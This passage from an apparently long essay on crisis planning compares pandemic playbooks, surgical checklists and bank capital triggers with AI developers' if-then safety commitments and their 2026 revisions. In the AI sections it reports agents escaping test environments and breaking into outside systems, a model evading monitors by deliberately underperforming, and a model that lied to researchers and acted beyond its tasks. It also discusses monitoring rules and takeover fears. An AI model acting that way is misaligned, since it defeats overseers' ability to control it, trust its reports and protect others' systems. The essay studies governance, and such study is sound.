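
McEnany also said that two better documents had replaced the playbook: a 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan and a report on Crimson Contagion, a large pandemic exercise held in August 2019. This was partly true. The government was using an adapted version of the 2018 plan in March 2020. But the Crimson Contagion report was a review of an exercise, finished only in January 2020. The playbook was also meant to complement the health department's crisis action plan for pandemic flu, so a newer action plan did not obviously make it redundant.

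The newer plan did not last long either. It put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge, and the president confirmed this on 13 March, but five days later he told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to lead the response. FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report Key Findings and Recommendations* explains that no federal plan had provided for this, and that neither FEMA's headquarters nor its regional offices had an up-to-date plan for taking the lead. The DHS OIG (2021), the inspector general for FEMA's parent department, found that FEMA still had no clear guidance on who was responsible for what.

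We can't know how much the playbook would have helped. It could have prompted officials to count the masks in the national stockpile sooner, but the stockpile held few. McEnany blamed the Obama administration for not replacing those used in earlier emergencies, though by then the Trump administration had had three years to replace them.

### A checklist that hospitals ticked

Hospitals in many countries have adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, so researchers can compare different ways of getting people to use a plan. The checklist is meant for every operation, not just emergencies. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to go through 19 items in all, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Managers or a ministry usually decide whether to adopt the checklist, but the surgeon and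 nurses have to carry it out. This takes a few minutes, and the surgeon has to let others interrupt.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, comparing nearly 4,000 patients before its introduction with a similar number after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then effectively required its hospitals to use a checklist by making them publish how often they did so. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

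In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but such reports can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital that recorded 100% compliance, and found that teams completed an average of 4 of the 13 items they were supposed to check before the first cut.

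The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could explain some of the change, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. The Ontario result has weaknesses too, since three months is a short time to change how surgeons work and deaths were already rare. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This range rules out a halving of deaths in Ontario, but not a smaller benefit that would still save many lives.

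Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

In South Carolina, fourteen hospitals completed a voluntary programme, open to every hospital in the state, that helped staff adapt the checklist, test it and train each other. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at these hospitals between 2010 and 2013, while they rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme probably have keener managers, who may have been improving other things too.

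The checklist probably helps when a team takes it seriously, though less than the 2009 study suggested. A ministry can require hospitals to report that they use it, but the evidence that such a requirement alone saves lives is weak.

### Plans written to reassure

Some plans could never have worked. The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations sometimes have to show they can control a danger nobody knows how to control. They then produce what he called "fantasy documents" to persuade regulators and the public that the danger is manageable. They often do this by treating the unknown danger as a version of a familiar one. American civil defence officials, for example, planned for nuclear war as if it were a very large natural disaster.

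He also studied oil spills. The consortium that ran Alaska's main oil terminal had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, the consortium's response barge was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Even if it had arrived on time, most of the oil would have stayed in the water, because crews had rarely recovered more than a small part of a large spill.

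Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying. They may believe in their plan, which makes it more dangerous, because an organisation that feels prepared may accept risks it would otherwise avoid. By his account, such a plan goes unused in a disaster because its purpose was to win the regulator's approval.

Eisenhower argued that planning is valuable even if people throw away the plan. The Credit Suisse case supports this view. In the autumn of 2022, officials worked on a draft law to guarantee central bank loans, so the government could adopt it within a day the following March. FINMA had also cut the time it needed to prepare a resolution to five days, down from seven to ten. Its chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said planning had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier, Swissinfo reports. The unused plan may also have helped the merger, because officials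 could tell Credit Suisse's chairman that the bank would not survive as it was if he refused UBS's offer.

But these benefits came from drafting laws, valuing assets and negotiating with foreign regulators. The Alaskan consortium got little from its five-hour promise because it had not kept a barge ready. So Eisenhower's reply applies only to plans backed by this kind of preparation. One way to check a plan is to ask whether anyone has done what it requires with the people and equipment available now.

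Credit Suisse's plan would have passed most of that test. FINMA rehearsed the valuation with live data in November 2022, and foreign regulators said they were ready to support the resolution. But nobody had ever bailed in a bank of that size, and the Expert Group left open whether the plan could have worked.

The company in the Friday case could apply the same test to its own rule. The rule is partly a fantasy if it requires staff to account for everything an escaped model did, but nobody has ever traced a model across the company's machines.

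### Triggers written into law

If people avoid using a plan because doing so has unwelcome consequences, one remedy is to take the choice away. The United States tried this with failing banks after regulators in the 1980s let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, stay open in the hope that they would recover. Closing one meant admitting a loss and angering its owners and their political allies, and regulators who waited could leave the problem to someone else. Many of the associations made risky investments with insured deposits and lost the money. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

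In 1991, Congress responded with *prompt corrective action*, a set of triggers based on a bank's capital, roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital. Regulators measure capital in several ways, the simplest of which is as a share of total assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
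| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of deposits |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | More than 2% but below 3% | Regulators must take further steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
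| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must normally take control of the bank within 90 days |

The last trigger is above zero so that regulators can close a bank while it can still repay its depositors. Regulators can delay if they and the deposit insurer agree that another approach would work better, but they have to justify the delay.

The rule may have made banks more careful. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after it took effect, though other new rules and a stronger economy make it hard to isolate the cause. But when the financial crisis came, the triggers did not keep losses down. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about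 as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. The inspectors general of the main banking regulators also concluded that year that the triggers often came too late.

Suppose a bank reports assets of 1,000 and capital of 60, but loans worth 50 will never be repaid. Its true capital is 10, or about 1% of its remaining assets, so regulators should already be taking control. But the bank writes off only 10 every three months.

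| Months since the loans went bad | Reported capital | Reported share of assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 3 | 50 | 5.1% | Well capitalised |
| 6 | 40 | 4.1% | Adequately capitalised |
| 9 | 30 | 3.1% | Undercapitalised |
| 12 | 20 | 2.1% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 15 | 10 | 1.1% | Critically undercapitalised |

Regulators who follow the law exactly might not close this bank for 18 months. If it loses another 20 in the meantime, its capital is gone and the insurance fund has to pay.

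Capital triggers can also miss a bank run. Washington Mutual was still well capitalised when regulators closed it in September 2008, after customers had withdrawn more than $16 billion in ten days. Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised in March 2023 when it lost $42 billion of deposits in one day. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the weekend it had to be rescued.

The Government Accountability Office recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that give earlier warning, such as ones based on the quality of a bank's loans. But earlier triggers cause more false alarms, and a public trigger can cause the crisis it is meant to detect. If depositors know that a falling share price will close their bank, they have a reason to withdraw their money as soon as the price falls. Credit Suisse passed up emergency loans from the central bank three times in late 2022, partly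 because it would have had to disclose them and feared what customers would think.

Legal wording can fail too. FINMA ordered the write-off of bonds whose terms were supposed to make them worthless if the bank needed public support. The court ruled that neither these terms nor the emergency law justified the order.

Even so, a law has an important advantage over a company's own rule, because a company can rewrite its rule when it becomes inconvenient, as some AI developers have done. American banks could not repeal the 2% trigger. The trigger addressed the problem Congress had in mind, which was that regulators would not act on problems they saw, but it could not make them act on losses that had not yet appeared in the accounts.

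### Rehearsal, named people and outside control

Rehearsal works best when the people who will make the decision take part. FINMA's exercise in November 2022 made the resolution more realistic, but only the committee of senior officials discussed the result, not the steering committee above it, which included the finance minister. The technical staff were therefore well prepared by early March, while the full cabinet had heard about the options only in general terms. In the Friday case, engineers could similarly become very good at shutting down a model without the chief executive ever practising the decision to keep it off.

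An exercise also does little good unless someone fixes the problems it reveals. Crimson Contagion exposed confusion about who would lead the federal response to a pandemic. McEnany said the White House had learned from this and put the vice-president in charge of a task force. But seven months after the exercise, the government was still changing the lead agency during the emergency.

Naming a decision-maker in advance would have saved FEMA some of that confusion, but only if the president had kept to the name. In the Swiss case, the law did name a decision-maker, FINMA, but FINMA needed money that others controlled. The Expert Group found that agreements between the three Swiss authorities required them to coordinate but did not make them jointly responsible, and that outsiders still couldn't tell who had actually made the decision. Planners should therefore name everyone whose consent the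 plan needs and get that consent beforehand. They should also name a post rather than a person and require a written handover, since Bossert and Maurer both took much of what they knew with them when they left.

The company could also give the trigger to an outsider, such as the auditor who holds one of the restart keys. The outsider has less to lose from a halt and can't be fired as easily as an employee. FINMA had this role at Credit Suisse, and its record is discouraging. It repeated some of its requests to the bank for years but very rarely turned them into formal orders. FINMA (2023) has asked for stronger legal powers, so weak powers may have been part of the problem. But FINMA had also weakened its own measure of capital in 2017, when it allowed Credit Suisse's parent company to value its subsidiaries in a way that later added about 15 billion francs to the parent's reported capital.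 Without this, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the autumn of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee concluded that the concession had hidden the parent's true condition and let it avoid raising capital when that might have been easier.

Outsiders also come under pressure. FINMA's chair resigned at the end of 2020, after political pressure on the regulator grew and his relationship with the finance minister deteriorated. The savings and loan regulators of the 1980s, who were also outsiders, preferred to wait.

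An auditor with a restart key should therefore also have direct access to the logs, a fixed term, and a fee set by someone other than the company's managers. Otherwise the company could decide what the auditor sees, or replace the auditor each year to find one who is easier to persuade. The company would also have to set aside enough money to survive a six-week halt, because an auditor who knows that refusing to turn the key will bankrupt the company is in much the same position as the Swiss ministers that Sunday.

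## What happened when AI developers set their conditions in advance?

Several frontier developers have published their own triggers since 2023 while racing each other, so their record is the closest thing to a real test of the Friday case. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in 2026, before it reached the levels at which it expected the pledge to be hardest to keep. The same year, OpenAI found that a new model might have crossed the company's highest threshold, and it had to decide within days how to respond.

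### If the model can do this, then we must do that

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

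In Karnofsky's main example, a model could advise a malicious person so well that this person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then release the model only if even determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. A developer that couldn't do both should not even store the model. Karnofsky added that this probably means pausing development at the first signs that the capability is near.

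People who disagree about AI can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the safeguards next year, and someone who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than regular tests. The rule also gives a company's staff a date to plan for.

It is hard to know when a model has the capability. The ideal experiment would be to have novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can allow. Researchers can have people practise on harmless substitutes in a laboratory, but that is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes might be dangerous or might only be good at answering test questions. Karnofsky therefore suggested acting when a model gets close to the threshold, without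 waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

He also discussed an escape clause for a developer whose rivals carry on regardless.

By the time Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this type, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. The policies differed in how much they settled in advance. Google DeepMind's policy listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but left the company to decide later which safeguards to use for which capabilities.

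### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Models at level 2 needed ordinary precautions, and models at level 3, which might help someone make biological weapons, needed much stronger ones. Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever it could build more powerful models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them.

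The 2023 version had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only after consulting governments.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a wider clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised to admit publicly how high the overall risk was and to press the US government to act. But the clause no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. A careless competitor could be enough, and companies in a race can usually find a competitor they consider careless.

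In its log of the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) also reported some small breaches of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had not used standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

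The policy had its first real effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could not show that its newest model was below the level 3 threshold and applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. These included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help with weapons. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but a company that relaxes a standard in the month it first has to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the standard is binding.

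### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks from its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Anthropic still expected to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

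Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow. Third, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

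Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead.

In 2023, Anthropic could not have known how ambiguous the tests would be or how American politics would change. But it had foreseen the third problem. By its own account, it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. It pledged to pause anyway. Because the pledge failed partly in a situation Anthropic had predicted, the change looks more like the time inconsistency described in earlier sections than a response to new information.

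The other argument for the change is that a pledge to pause gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a needless pause costs the company 40 and a missed danger costs it 100. Under the formula for setting a trigger, the company should declare the threshold crossed only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 40/140, or 29%. If a declaration instead leads only to a public report and extra safeguards, which cost 5 and would prevent half the harm, the company should declare at any chance above 5/55, or 9%. A milder rule can therefore lead to earlier and more honest warnings. But if the milder response would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the figure is 5/15, or 33%, and the company has even less reason to declare than under the pledge.

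There is some evidence that the pressure was real. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Nobody has shown that the pledge influenced the finding, but a company that has to stop if its model crosses a threshold should not be the only judge of whether it has, when that judgement is subjective.

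Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. People had joined the company, defended it and argued for lighter regulation partly because it had said it would stop if it couldn't proceed safely. Such a pledge is useful mainly when rivals are pressing ahead and stopping is expensive, so the critics did not accept those conditions as reasons to withdraw it. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear-cut thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

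Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the new version, replying that the policy had always been open to revision and that revising it openly was better than keeping a rule that encouraged convenient findings. The policy did provide for amendments from the beginning. But a reader of the 2023 pledge could reasonably have expected Anthropic to amend the details and keep the promise to pause, since that promise distinguished the policy from a statement of good intentions.

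The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave the rewrite a mixed verdict. The new reports give outsiders much more to examine than a bare statement that a model is below a threshold. But a company that misses a goal in its own roadmap only has to give itself a poor grade.

Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, but none of these revisions restored the pledge. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, to ask for an outside review, and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

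### What OpenAI had written down

OpenAI, by contrast, kept its thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

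The framework sets out what OpenAI must do before releasing a High model, but its only instruction for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap soon after publication.

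Anthropic had also deliberately left level 4 and above of its policy largely undefined until it knew more. Both companies had planned in detail for the milder dangers and left the most serious ones for later. This was understandable, since nobody knew what models that dangerous would be like, but it meant the companies would have to do much of their thinking under pressure.

The framework also has an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than the ones Anthropic wrote in 2024, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI's leaders decide what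 to do about each model and don't need anyone outside the company to agree. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, makes recommendations to them, and a committee of the board oversees them.

### A break-in and a threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI faced a crisis much like the invented Friday one. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Preparedness Framework had no threshold for an escape because its triggers were capabilities. OpenAI's later tests indicated that the safeguards for its public products would have prevented the attack, but they were not in place during the cybersecurity test.

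So OpenAI improvised. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the suspended work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart.

The second problem, which the framework did cover, came on the night of 6 August. After several days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

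OpenAI set stricter security requirements for Astra and paused only the work that did not yet meet them. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

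The table compares what OpenAI had settled beforehand with what it had to settle during the crisis.

| | Written in April 2025 | Decided in the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A definition of Critical capability | To act when it could not rule Critical out |
| Response | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Pause the Astra work that fell short of new requirements |
| Safeguards | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of all Astra's work with tools |
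| Length | None stated | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how one reads it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. On the strictest reading, OpenAI would have had to stop all development of Astra. But "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is Critical, so arguably the instruction to halt did not yet apply. The instruction also lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards, which a company can do in a document on the same day. The framework also requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development, and OpenAI's decision to pause whatever fell short of the new requirements fits that provision better than the instruction to halt.

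OpenAI was also late in updating its framework, which it had expected to do before any model became Critical. Eleven days after the Astra warning, it was still promising a revision.

It is harder to say which of the two events caused the two-week pause. The August statement gives both as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links the pause to the Hugging Face incident alone. The restrictions on Astra's own work followed directly from the threshold, so the framework explains part of what OpenAI did. The pause was the most visible part, and it may have been more a response to the attack, which nobody had planned for.

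By the end of August, OpenAI had one clear if-then rule. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong. In April, such a rule would have helped the chief executive in the Friday case. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

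### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced its formal finding that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The same day, it announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

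There was strong evidence that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

OpenAI released the model with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and defenders would get wider access later. The public version would refuse more requests, including some legitimate ones, and a monitor would stop tasks that looked unauthorised.

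In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got through. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk from repeated attempts is one reason to add a monitor that looks at a user's whole history.

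OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. According to the safety overview published with the model, OpenAI now requires any similar model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

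According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote, and in tests designed to encourage evasion, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately performing badly. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on this reasoning, so one of the safeguards that justified the release was becoming less dependable as the models improved.

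Under the framework, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders saw these results and judged that the safeguards did. Another group could have seen the same results and waited, and nothing in the framework would have shown that either group was wrong.

### A model that missed the bar

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

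OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, during internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

In some ways this is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell. But the decision was based on how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, not on the thresholds in the 2025 framework, which measure what a model can do. OpenAI had decided in advance to set a standard for behaviour, saying in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had not published a score or test result that outsiders could use to judge whether a model met that standard. A company that keeps its standard private can quietly raise it when a model worries its staff,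 as OpenAI seems to have done, or at least could have done, and can quietly lower it when a rival is about to launch.

The loss was also limited. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement to its best product rather than its place in the market.

### Agreeing to slow down

Between the two Astra decisions, the leaders of the main American developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes their statements, which came over nine hours on Saturday 12 September. At ten in the morning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay warning that AI agents out of human control might take over the whole internet, perhaps within six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that Amodei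 was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the essay's direction was correct.

Statements like these are weak commitments by Schelling's standards, because anyone can see them but nobody is penalised for going back on them. Altman did give something up when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted regulations that favoured them.

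Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and later began working with such evaluators. The other two steps need partners. Amodei also held that democracies could slow down only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allowed. His position is close to a conditional pledge and has the usual difficulty, since nobody knows exactly how large the lead is.

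On 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
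- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is two pages long and voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. None of the four layers contains a trigger or commits anyone to slow down. If an auditor reported that a model had escaped and that the controls had failed, the company could still decide under the accord whether to keep training. But the accord creates some of what an if-then commitment would need, because a trigger is of little use unless someone independent can check whether a model has set it off.

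In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. He writes that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards these voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run.

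In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the trigger is a belief held by the company's own leaders. In 2023, the trigger had at least been whether Anthropic met a set of published requirements.

### Would they have slowed down anyway?

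OpenAI slowed down in August with a written threshold in force, and Anthropic slowed down in November, nine months after removing its pledge. These two cases are not enough to show whether written commitments make a difference, because each company slowed down only once and for different reasons.

A better comparison might be August, when OpenAI and Anthropic faced some of the same pressures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough to continue, only days before OpenAI announced its pause. By late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI, which had kept its thresholds, slowed down, while Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge, carried on. This fits the view that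 the text matters, but there are other possible explanations. The Hugging Face attack may have been more serious than Anthropic's incidents, Astra may have been more dangerous than anything Anthropic had in training, and Anthropic's safeguards may have been better.

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions straight after the attack, before the Astra finding, and no published threshold required them. A frightened company can evidently stop some of its work without a rule. But Astra had not attacked anyone, so when OpenAI restricted it, the company had only test results to go on. Without a definition of Critical capability, those results could have passed for good news about a very capable product. The 2025 definition gave staff something to test for and gave the company a reason to announce the problem the day after finding it.

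Anthropic's experience in 2025 supports the same conclusion. By its own account, it developed better classifiers because it needed them to comply with level 3. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy worked, but the classifiers exist, and other developers have since introduced similar ones. In both cases, the written rule seems to have affected what people looked for and built beforehand more than it affected the decision to stop. OpenAI chose the scope and length of its pause during the crisis, and Anthropic entirely withdrew its commitment to stop.

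Neither rule was much of a commitment device. Anthropic could remove its pledge without permission from anyone outside the company, and doing so mainly hurt its reputation. OpenAI's framework let its own leaders decide whether Astra was Critical and whether the safeguards were sufficient. If the chief executive in the Friday case had given an auditor one of the restart keys, she would have bound herself more tightly than either company did.

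The pauses were also short. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and released Astra within a month of the warning. It reported "great cost and delays", but it still had a leading model to sell afterwards. Anthropic's delay is less than a week old, and it came after its main American rivals had endorsed a slower pace, which should make going first less frightening. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if its rule required it to pause for six months while a rival overtook it. Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy suggest that it did not expect to keep such a rule, and it may have been more candid about this than companies whose promises nobody has yet tested.

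### Rehearsing the day after

The companies have also begun to prepare for a disaster they fail to prevent. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

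OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The exercises Curi describes are mostly about politics. The planners assume the public will turn against the companies and Democrats in Congress will try to shut AI down quickly. They expect lawmakers to struggle, because many of them know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on spending on data centres, and anyone can already download capable models that no company can switch off. The main result is a rush to educate members of Congress. The executives know regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

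This is sensible up to a point, because a Congress that has never discussed the subject would otherwise have to improvise, and explaining the options beforehand could keep it from passing a bad law. But the companies have an interest in which options Congress hears about. A plan to protect an industry from the public's anger could resemble what Clarke called a fantasy document if lawmakers took it as proof that the industry could handle the disaster itself.

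Rehearsing the politics would do little to help the engineers during the attack. They would need to know who can shut down a model that thousands of hospitals and banks are using, which customers to warn first, and whether a rival whose model has the same flaw will answer the phone. Curi reports no exercises on those questions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers a small part of the first question, and only for models still inside the company.

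## Is planning worthwhile if the main actors may not adopt the plan?

A sceptic can point to several of the cases so far. American officials set aside their pandemic playbook, the Swiss government passed over a resolution that was ready to use, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Most plans for AI crises start from a weaker position than these did, because their authors work at think tanks or universities and can't order a company or a government to do anything. If nobody in charge accepts such a plan, it changes nothing in the crisis, and it may do harm beforehand by leading people to assume that someone has dealt with the problem. It also takes time that its authors could have spent pushing for a law this year.

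### How likely does adoption have to be?

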